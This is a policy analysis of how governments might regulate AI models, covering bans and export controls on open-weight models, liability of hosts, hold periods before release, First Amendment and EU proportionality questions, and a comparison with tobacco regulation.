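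Payment companies have pressured model distributors without a government order. Civitai, a site where people share image generators, lost its card processor in May 2025 after a dispute over explicit content, but stayed online. Blocking payments would have even less effect on a site that gives weights away.

Large businesses are easy to find and likely to obey. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes a November 2026 report on an investigation by two US House committees. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built the main model of its Cursor coding tool on one from Moonshot. The investigators concluded that Chinese models were widespread in the American economy, largely because they cost less, but that the extent of their use was hard to track. An order to stop using a Chinese model would therefore also miss firms that do not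 know what their suppliers run.

### Which points export law can reach

The US government used export law against Anthropic in June, but that law is poorly suited to published weights because export rules generally exempt information that anyone can already obtain. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the January 2025 rule on closed weights did the same. Cheung and Wang wrote in August that the United States had no legal tools for regulating published weights.

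Khawam is less pessimistic because he considers controls on more than the weights. Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle* summarises his September article as arguing that export controls can meaningfully reduce the risks at particular chokepoints, such as the supply of computing power and services that help customers adapt a model. Controls on the weights themselves face legal and practical obstacles.

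Chips are physical goods that a few companies make, and a company that fine-tunes models for customers can check who those customers are. A licence requirement for this service could stop such a company from helping a foreign group that wants a version of Heron trained to attack hospitals. Honest foreign customers would pay for the checks or lose the service. The requirement would not stop a group that has the chips and skills to adapt Heron itself.

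*Where the Weight Lies* (Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers, November 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement one, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. US officials could design such a ban in several ways, and each would apply to different people.

One way is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies to which Americans may not send controlled goods or technology without a licence. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said in July that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to it. But the list restricts what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads a free model may send nothing. Treasury sanctions, which Secretary Scott Bessent had said were possible,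 could prohibit a wider range of dealings with a developer. Lawfare mentions another idea from that summer's debate, which was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. That would put the legal risk on American hosts.

The government could also copy its action against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used separate rules on foreign technology to ban the company from selling its products in the United States. Customers could legally keep the software they had, but Kaspersky had to stop sending updates that September, which made the software much less useful. A downloaded model keeps working without updates, so the same order against a model's developer would affect existing users much less.

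Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update* summarises Ben Vagle's argument that the export control system is currently the only realistic tool for regulating open-weight models and would let the government restrict them with few checks. A small company that lost its main model under these controls might get as little warning as Anthropic's customers did in June.

### Whom a ban would stop

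Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks officials give up on enforcement too early. He argued in Tech Policy Press in August that people who want a dangerous model would have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach all of these companies. Copies would survive on the illegal markets that sell stolen credit cards and drugs, but ordinary companies don't buy there. Governments also ban child sexual abuse images and copyright infringement, although both persist.

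He wants to ban only models that fail a safety assessment, and he accepts that US law cannot easily reach companies and customers abroad. To address this, he proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical dangers. He would also require any model sold in the United States to meet safety rules, which would give American negotiators something to bargain with.

The 2023 leak of Meta's first LLaMA model supports Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop only lawful Americans. Meta gave the model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept using them, and they didn't need Hugging Face or a large American cloud company to do so. A US ban also could not easily reach ModelScope, a Chinese distributor run by Alibaba.

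Unlike that LLaMA model, the largest models today cannot run on modest equipment. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so running it requires at least 11 data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Anyone without such machines would have to rent them, and a cloud host could refuse. MacCarthy's case is therefore stronger for the largest models than for smaller ones.

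The value of a ban depends mostly on who would do the damage. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people would misuse Heron, 950 of them casual and 50 skilled. A ban that stops 80% of the casual ones and 10% of the skilled ones stops 765 people in all. If a skilled attacker does 100 times as much harm as a casual one, the ban prevents only about 21% of the harm. If a skilled attacker does ten times as much, it prevents about 56%. Someone who expects most harm to come from scams and sexual images should therefore find MacCarthy more persuasive than someone who fears foreign intelligence services would.

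Lawful users would lose under either assumption. Rosenquist, in *To Ban or Not Ban Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, points to Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model after the July break-in and thinks a sweeping ban would probably do much more harm than good. Just Security, an online law journal, objects that export controls on open models would end open access by requiring developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, and would hardly affect people who misuse models within the country.

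The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, would rather "regulate conduct, not code". Under this approach, the government would punish a hacker who misuses Heron, and the bookkeeper could keep using a copy. But prosecutors have to find the hacker, who may be abroad, and they usually act after the damage is done. This approach works best where attacks are small and traceable, while a ban is more useful where one attack could be catastrophic.

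### What a host owes for running or changing a model

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on the personal site of the software developer Dries Buytaert, notes that open weights can divide control of a model among a developer, a site that distributes the files, a team that fine-tunes them and a company that builds them into a product. If responsibility follows control, a host that runs Heron unchanged should answer for what it can do, such as screening requests, keeping records and cutting off abusers. A host that retrains Heron should also answer for how the new version behaves.

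The AI LEAD Act would make a similar distinction for product liability. No federal statute yet sets safety duties for a host that only runs a copied model. State chatbot laws apply to whoever operates the chatbot, which is often the host's customer.

Developers rarely fill this gap by contract. Chae and colleagues found that 85% of the 500 models had an explicit licence, but only 21% referred to an acceptable-use policy. Most had permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use, change and pass on the model and may override a separate policy that prohibits certain uses. American courts are also sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link. Even a developer with an enforceable policy often can't see what people do with its model.

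Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores files for others is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but it must act promptly once it does. The AI Act puts the main duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, normally the developer. According to European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a developer remains the provider when it uploads its model to a distributor's site. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its release, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product there becomes the provider instead.

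Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot know how much computation the original took and the original has systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The new provider's documentation duties cover only the modification. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's courts ultimately decide what the law means.

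Heron took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, so a host would have to use about a third as many, 6.7 × 10^25, to modify it before becoming a provider. A typical fine-tuning job might use only 10^21. The rule therefore exempts small firms that adapt Heron to invoices or medical notes, but it also exempts someone who strips out Heron's refusals, because that takes little computation. MacCarthy reports that people can remove the safeguards from some open models within minutes. The amount of computation used to modify a model is thus a poor measure of how dangerous the result is. A better safety test would be whether the modifier weakened the model's safeguards or added a dangerous ability, though a regulator would find that harder to check.

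### The CHINA FIREWALL Act and government purchasing

A government can refuse to buy a model without restricting anyone else's use of it. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the CHINA FIREWALL Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. New Jersey 101.5 describes the ban more broadly, as covering Chinese-developed models in all federal agencies.

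MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies* describes an earlier attempt, the No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025, which covered AI from companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party and other foreign adversaries. An agency could have used such a model with approval from Congress and the White House budget office. Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek under a Department of Homeland Security order. The House report of November 2026 recommended extending the exclusion to other Chinese models, to federal contract work and to sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

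These limits protect the government directly and citizens only indirectly, because the government holds their records. Agencies and their suppliers must use more expensive models or do without. The usual argument for the limits is that American data should not go to China. That is a good reason to avoid an app whose servers are in China, but a Chinese model running on an American agency's own computers need not send data anywhere. The remaining dangers are hidden behaviour and insecure code, which are harder to rule out by testing.

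The ban would be hardest to enforce on software that relies on a Chinese model. A contractor might use an American company's coding tool without knowing that the tool's model began as a Chinese one, as Cursor's did. Congress would have to decide whether further training by an American company makes such a model American. If it does, companies could easily avoid the ban. If not, agencies would need a record of every model's origins, which Chae and colleagues' findings suggest they would struggle to get.

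### Competition among hosts

Competition among hosts keeps open-weight models cheap, but a duty that costs every host the same amount can drive out the smaller ones. Suppose that screening customers costs a host $2 million a year and that the going price is $1 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A host that processes ten trillion tokens a year would spend 20 cents per million tokens on screening. One that processes a trillion would spend $2 per million, twice the price it can charge, and would probably withdraw. The remaining hosts would have less reason to keep prices low. Lighter duties for small hosts would preserve more competition, but abusers could move to those hosts.

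Open-weight models also affect people who never use one, because a frontier developer that fears losing customers to them has to lower its price or improve its product. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that customers who leave a frontier developer for a cheap substitute have decided that the better model isn't worth the extra money. Many customers have already switched. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers can switch easily, so the share is probably lower elsewhere.

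Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban on Chinese models with US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. It also warns that a ban could lead to retaliation. A second essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China but would lead foreign universities and start-ups to build on Chinese models.

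### What a 30-day or 60-day hold can buy

Open-weight models also limit how much a government gains by delaying a hosted model. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If Heron is a closed frontier model, an open model with similar abilities will probably be available to anyone, without filters, about 120 days after Heron is finished.

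Suppose Heron can find flaws in 600 hospital systems, and specialists with access to it can repair five systems a day. A comparable open model appears on day 120, whatever happens to Heron. The table compares no hold, a hold with early access for officials only, and a hold with early access for both officials and the specialists.

| Arrangement | Repaired when the public gets Heron | Repaired when the open model appears |
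|---|---|---|
| No hold | 0 | 600 |
| 30 days, officials only | 0 | 450 |
| 60 days, officials only | 0 | 300 |
| 30 days, specialists included | 150 | 600 |
| 60 days, specialists included | 300 | 600 |

A hold helps the hospitals against attackers who would have got round Heron's safeguards, but it gives the hospitals a lead only if their specialists can use the model during the hold. Restricted access programmes such as Anthropic's provide this kind of access. The 30 days in the June executive order come before trusted partners receive the model, so they resemble the table's second row unless officials pass on what they find. Officials may still find a weakness in that time that the developer then repairs, a benefit the table doesn't include.

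The result also depends on how open developers catch up. If they rely on distilling Heron's outputs, they cannot start until Heron is available, so a 30-day hold could delay the open model by up to 30 days. The specialists would then finish all 600 repairs even if officials had kept Heron to themselves at first.

A 30-day hold takes from ordinary users a quarter of the period in which Heron can do things that no open model can, and a 60-day hold takes half. The developer loses the same share of the period in which it can charge most. The shares are smaller if open models are further behind. National Law Review reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. With a gap that long, 30 days is an eighth of the period and 60 days is a quarter.

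The gap for a particular model can differ from the average. On 16 July, about five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above Fable on a major coding leaderboard, and promised the full weights by 27 July. A 60-day hold on Fable would have lasted into August, when users could already have downloaded K3. But the leaderboard does not test attacks on real networks, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for hacking tasks.

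## Free speech and other legal limits on restricting models

A developer or customer that loses a model to a government order can go to court. In the United States, the two main arguments are that the order violates the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and that Congress never gave officials the power they used. Both arguments protect developers and users, but when they succeed, the result may harm the people officials meant to protect, such as the patients of a hospital that hackers attack.

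The outcome of a First Amendment case often depends on which test the court applies. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that target speech because of its content. The government must then show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually fails. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass, when a law has another aim and burdens speech incidentally. If a law doesn't restrict speech, the First Amendment is no obstacle.

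### Whether publishing weights is speech

The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export controls required him to get the State Department's permission to share it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the department refused permission for both the source code and the academic paper describing the program. Bernstein sued and won.

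A panel of appeals judges also ruled for Bernstein in 1999, on narrower grounds. The judges found that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write and read, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. They declined to say the same of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the State Department settled first and let Bernstein publish his work. The opinion therefore binds no court, although many have cited it.

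Later courts agreed that source code can be speech but did not always protect its distribution. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs as speech yet upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did.

Rozenshtein argues that weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because they are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and people use them mainly to make a computer do something. He also rejects the idea that code counts as speech whenever it conveys information about itself. He borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which would be speech under that test because handing someone a padlock is the best way to show how it works. Mark and Scher (2025) similarly conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment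 probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights.

Paradis (2024) disagrees in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He compares a language model to an anthology because its developers choose which texts to train it on and how much influence each should have. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated curating other people's speech as expression. He adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's, so the weights reflect a point of view. He doesn't think it matters that people can't read the weights, since they can't read the raw data of a digital photograph either, and courts protect music that has no literal meaning.

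The photograph is an imperfect comparison, because decoding the file returns the picture its maker chose, while running a model produces text that nobody chose. Paradis acknowledges this difference but sees no basis in existing law for the distinction. Vagle (2026) still considered the question unclear in October 2026 in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, so both positions rest on scholars' arguments.

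How much the answer matters depends on the restriction. Suppose Congress banned the publication of any model that scored above a fixed level on a test of breaking into hospital networks, and Heron exceeded it. If weights are not speech, Heron's developer has no speech claim of its own, though Rozenshtein accepts that its users might have one if the ban kept them from using Heron at all. If weights are partly speech, a court would probably use the test from *United States v. O'Brien*. *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, an article by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, explains the test. O'Brien burned his draft card in 1966 to protest against the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the law punished him for destroying the card, not for his message. A ban based on hacking skill also has a purpose unrelated to any message, so it could pass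 if it went no further than necessary. Lawfare published a similar argument, that a limit on weights targets the dangerous abilities they enable.

Under Paradis's view, the same ban would face strict scrutiny. It might still survive, because preventing attacks on hospitals is a compelling interest and the ban is narrow. A ban on publishing any model's weights would be much harder to defend, because it would cover small models that pose no danger. A threshold of 10^26 operations is an imprecise measure of hacking skill, and that imprecision would matter under either test, but more under strict scrutiny.

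In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, but applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress had worried about China collecting Americans' data. The same reasoning applies to limits on a Chinese chatbot app that sends conversations to China, but not to limits on Chinese model weights that run on a computer in the United States.

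### Whether a permission requirement is a prior restraint

A prior restraint stops people from publishing something, whereas most limits on speech punish them afterward. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court described preventing them as the main purpose of press freedom.

National security does not automatically overcome this presumption. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

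Mark and Scher distinguish this type of order, which they call a classic prior restraint, from an administrative one, which requires people to get an official's approval before publishing. They think a ban on publishing AI research would be a classic restraint and could be upheld only to prevent a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect courts to treat licensing of models as administrative and to allow it if it has the right safeguards.

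Those safeguards come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him, even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court found the procedure unfair and overturned the conviction. A cinema owner who disagreed with the board had to start the court case himself, and one owner had needed six months to win on appeal. The Court held that the censor must go to court and prove its case, that any restraint before then must be brief and of fixed length, and that a court must decide promptly.

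Suppose the law requires Heron's developer to submit the model to an agency 30 days before release. The table shows what the three safeguards would require of that review and how fully three of the bills in Congress provide them.

| Safeguard | A 30-day review that has it | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
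| Short, fixed deadline | The developer may release Heron on day 31 unless the agency has gone to court | 30 days, plus one extension of 30; the developer may go ahead if the agency is late | Up to 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, which is renewable | None |
| Government must go to court and prove the danger | The agency asks a judge to extend the hold and presents its test results | None in press accounts | The department must show its evidence, but at its own hearing, and only if the developer asks for one | None |
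| Prompt court decision | The judge rules within days or a few weeks | None in press accounts | Before a final order, courts hear only constitutional objections | None |

Earlier cases suggest how long "brief" is. In 1968 the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film-licensing system in which 50 to 57 days could pass before a case reached a judge. In 1971 it accepted a customs procedure for seized photographs after interpreting the law to include two deadlines, 14 days to start a court case and 60 more to finish it. A 30-day review falls between the 14 days the Court accepted and the 50 to 57 it rejected, and a 60-day review is longer than both. But a court might allow more time for testing Heron for hacking skills, which takes weeks, whereas officials can watch a film in two hours.

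A court might also require fewer safeguards than *Freedman* does. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that Chicago's permit requirement for large park events did not need the full safeguards because officials did not judge what anyone would say. They needed only clear standards that a court could check. The government could argue that a review of a model's hacking skills does not judge content either. It could not make that argument if the review also examined whether Heron's answers were politically biased.

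The safeguards also pose a greater risk to the public when the product is a set of weights. If a judge wrongly lets a hosted model launch, the agency can have it withdrawn after winning on appeal, but it cannot retrieve published weights. That is a good reason to keep the hold in place while the judge decides. The developer would lose sales during the hold, so the judge's deadline would matter even more. Vagle thinks any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech. Published standards and deadlines would also address some of the complaints about the 2026 reviews, whose criteria the administration had not published.

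### Whether a chatbot's outputs are speech, and whose

Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death was the first case to raise the question of whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Character.AI's developer asked the court to dismiss the suit, comparing the app's personas to video game characters, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that the company also argued that listeners have a right to receive speech whatever its source.

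On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case. Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* quotes her as "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, calls this a tension, because the court had not yet accepted that there was any speech to receive. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that the company had no automatic right to appeal at that point. The later settlement ended the case, so the ruling remains one trial judge's provisional view, which does not bind other courts.

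Scholars and advocates have proposed several possible speakers, including a chatbot's developer and its user. *Chatbot Output Can Reflect Human Expression* (2025), from the digital rights group EFF, argues that outputs can reflect the choices of a chatbot's makers as well as its users. It warns that if outputs had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) makes a similar case based on the right to receive information and on editorial control. Mark and Scher see the user as the speaker, since someone who writes a campaign leaflet with a chatbot is still expressing a view, even if the wording is not quite what they intended.

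Peter Salib, a law professor, thinks that a chatbot's output is nobody's speech. A chatbot can state countless opinions that neither its developer nor its user has ever held, so its answers no more express the developer's thoughts than a child's words express a parent's. He still thinks the First Amendment offers some protection, because it applies, though less strictly, to regulation of tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. *The Listener's First Amendment* proposes starting from the listeners and leaving aside whether a machine can speak. Supreme Court precedent gives this approach some support. In 1965 the Court struck down a rule that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, although the foreign authors had no rights in the case.

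Under any of these theories, whether the right belongs to the developer, the user or the listener, somebody could challenge a law that forbade chatbots to criticise the president. The theories differ more over liability for injury. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes two mushroom hunters who relied on an encyclopedia that misidentified a poisonous species and both needed liver transplants. An appeals court rejected their suit against the publisher, holding that product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it. FIRE fears that if developers had to pay for every harmful answer, they would block useful subjects such as home repairs and health.

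That is a serious drawback for users, but the comparison with a book has limits. Unlike an encyclopedia, which gives every reader the same page, a chatbot can respond for months to one person who says he wants to die. A court could hold a company liable for failing to interrupt those conversations without deciding that any particular sentence was wrong. FIRE acknowledges that a system acting as a companion or carrying out tasks may raise different questions from one that gives information.

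The next test is likely to come from Florida, where families and survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that one widow, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, is contesting the company's First Amendment defence. OpenAI replied that a chatbot is not a product and that the company is not liable for criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 25 November that the company had asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the suits.

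In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that requires parental consent before platforms show minors personalised feeds, a ruling that may influence these cases. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, he reasoned that the feeds mirror users' own interests and do not express the platforms' views. A state could make the same argument about a chatbot that flatters its users by repeating their opinions. But a chatbot composes its replies, while a feed only arranges posts that people wrote, so the comparison does not settle whose speech the replies are.

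Disclosure laws raise a related problem because they force companies to speak. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn that state disclosure rules for AI firms may violate the First Amendment, and describe California as an early test case. Courts usually let governments require companies to state uncontroversial facts about a product, but a requirement to publish opinions about a model's risks is more open to challenge.

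### What the 2025 age-verification ruling covers

Texas requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in June 2025. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see such material, and that adults have a right to see it but no right to avoid proving their age. It therefore treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. The dissenting justices would have applied strict scrutiny, though they thought the law might survive it.

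The ruling strongly supports age checks for chatbots built to write pornography. It also weakens the argument that age checks are unconstitutional simply because they inconvenience adults. But the Court was dealing with material that minors had no right to see, and most of what a companion chatbot writes is lawful for minors, such as a conversation with a 15-year-old about a bad day at school.

For chatbot conversations with minors, the more relevant precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* relies on this case against Adam's Law. It objects that nobody can say exactly what counts as excessive praise, and that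 the law pressures companies to check ages. The GUARD Act, which would bar minors from companion chatbots altogether, is more vulnerable to the free speech objection.

California also lost in 2011 because its studies showed a correlation between violent games and aggression but did not prove that the games caused it. Much of the evidence on chatbots and loneliness has the same weakness, and the controlled trials enrolled adults. States would do better to defend limits on specific features, such as late-night notifications or a chatbot's claims to have feelings, as regulation of a product's design. They could also argue that the outputs are not speech, a question no higher court has decided.

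The ruling gives the least support to age checks on general-purpose chatbots. Almost none of the bookkeeper's questions to Heron are sexual, so a rule that made her prove her age before asking about invoices would burden far more lawful speech than the Texas law does. A rule that required age checks only when a user asks for explicit material would be easier to defend.

### Whether export law reaches hosted models

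Officials need statutory authority for an order even if it raises no speech problem. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied partly on section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That section allows interim controls by letter, but only for technologies that officials have identified through a process involving several departments and public comment.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether the export rules cover people who only use a model. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner counts as an export only if someone "releases" it, and a Fable user never sees the weights. The government could argue that the answers, which the user does see, contain controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models and did not name any such answers, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access alone is not a release. The essay suggests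 that the department could instead have added the models to its public list of controlled items. That would make it clearer that weights need a licence to leave the country, but a customer abroad who queries a model still doesn't receive its weights.

The department's own advice makes its position harder to defend. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that in 2011 the department told a cloud provider that the provider was not the exporter of technology its customers stored, and so needed no licences for foreign IT staff who could access the data. Anthropic's case differs because it was running its own model. Agencies can also change their interpretation, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* notes that export law seems, at first glance, broad enough to cover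 AI systems.

Since 2024 courts have had to interpret unclear laws for themselves, and they are less willing to accept an agency's reading. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to climate rules in 2022, an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. In February 2026 the Court held that an emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, although only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that the doctrine should not apply to national security or foreign policy.

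An 18-day order against one company may not be important enough to trigger the doctrine, but a permanent licence requirement for every frontier model probably would be. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to create one. They also doubt that agencies' usual procedures are fast enough for AI, so the law would need to allow quick decisions.

Legion, a Fable customer, sued over the letter in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It also planned to seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide unless it finds that similar controls could be imposed again and end just as quickly. Legion's case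 is also harder because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the ordinary law on court review of agencies, which leaves challengers mostly to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

Officials can issue such letters with few internal checks. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told lawmakers that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) adds that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Acting quickly helps the government when a danger is real, but any mistake harms customers before anyone outside the department can point it out.

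### Proportionality in Europe

Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, says the debate over AI speech centres on the United States but could have legal effects in Europe. European courts can judge a restriction on its merits without first deciding whether a model's output is speech. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business as well as freedom of expression, so a developer can challenge a ban as a limit on its business.

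The Charter requires any limit on these rights to have a basis in law, leave their core intact, and be proportionate. To judge proportionality, a court asks whether the measure can achieve a legitimate aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive for the benefit. Europe has no American-style presumption against prior restraints, but the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, examines them with particular care because news loses its value quickly.

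Suppose the European Commission told Heron's developer to withdraw the model after researchers found a way to make it attack hospital networks. Withdrawal would protect hospitals if Heron were a hosted model, but would help much less if thousands of people already had the weights. The developer could argue that blocking certain requests, or limiting some functions to verified customers, would protect hospitals equally well. If the court agreed, the order would fail at the second step. Otherwise, the court would weigh the danger to patients against the losses of the developer and customers such as the bookkeeper. A short suspension with a review date would be easier to justify than an indefinite ban. When an EU court upheld the suspension of the Russian broadcaster RT in 2022, it took into account that the measure was temporary and reversible.

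Under this approach, courts consider lost income that an American court might ignore if it found no speech at stake. But EU judges usually give legislators wide discretion on complex technical and economic questions, and overturn a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate. A developer has a better chance of overturning one badly reasoned order than the AI Act's whole system of duties.

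## Comparison with tobacco control

Tobacco companies can invoke free speech to defend their advertising but not their products, because a cigarette is not a form of expression. That is one reason governments control tobacco more tightly than almost anything else adults may lawfully buy. People who want limits on chatbots often cite these controls as a model. But the controls protect different people in different ways, so some may suit AI much better than others.

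Most tobacco control measures restrict sellers rather than smokers. The British law described in the University of Bath's *Tobacco control researchers welcome the landmark Tobacco and Vapes Act* makes it an offence to sell tobacco to anyone born after a set date, or to buy it for them, but a young person who smokes commits no offence. Chatbot laws follow the same pattern; California's Adam's Law, for example, penalises the operator and not the child.

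### How the FDA gained power over tobacco

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, declared that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. It issued rules against selling cigarettes to minors and against some kinds of advertising. Tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*. The majority reasoned that the FDA would have to ban cigarettes, because the law on medical devices did not let it leave an unsafe device on sale and the agency had found that cigarettes kill. The majority held that Congress clearly did not want a ban, because it had passed several laws on cigarette labels and advertising that assumed cigarettes would remain on sale.

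Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco nine years later, in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The act bars the agency from banning all cigarettes or requiring makers to cut nicotine to zero. Within those limits, the FDA may act when it finds that doing so is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Lindblom (2020), in *What Is "Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health"*, observed that, more than a decade later, nobody had settled exactly what this phrase means or how far it constrains the agency.

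The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic also applied an existing law to a product that the law's drafters had probably not considered. If a court rejected such a letter, Congress might take years to fill the gap in the law, as it did with tobacco. That delay protected cigarette makers from federal rules and harmed teenagers who started smoking in the meantime.

### Permission to sell a new product

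The 2009 Act's strictest tool is premarket authorisation, set out in *Section 910 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, as reproduced by the FDA. A tobacco product is new if it was not on the American market on 15 February 2007, or if its maker has since modified it, even by changing one ingredient. The maker must give the FDA everything it knows, or should know, about the product's health risks, along with its ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed labels. The agency has 180 days to decide, and must refuse if the maker has not shown that selling the product would be appropriate for the protection of the public health.

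Makers of medicines must show that their products are safe and effective, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* explains. No cigarette could pass that test, and for tobacco the FDA instead weighs a product's risks and benefits to the whole population, including people who don't use it. The agency must consider whether the product would make existing users more or less likely to quit and other people more or less likely to start.

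Suppose 100,000 people would buy a new electronic cigarette. If 30,000 are smokers who switch and gain four years of life each, and the other 70,000 are non-smokers who lose one year each, the population gains 50,000 years of life. If only 15,000 are smokers who switch and the other 85,000 are non-smokers, the population loses 25,000 years, and the FDA should refuse to authorize the product. These numbers are invented, but the same product can pass or fail depending on who buys it.

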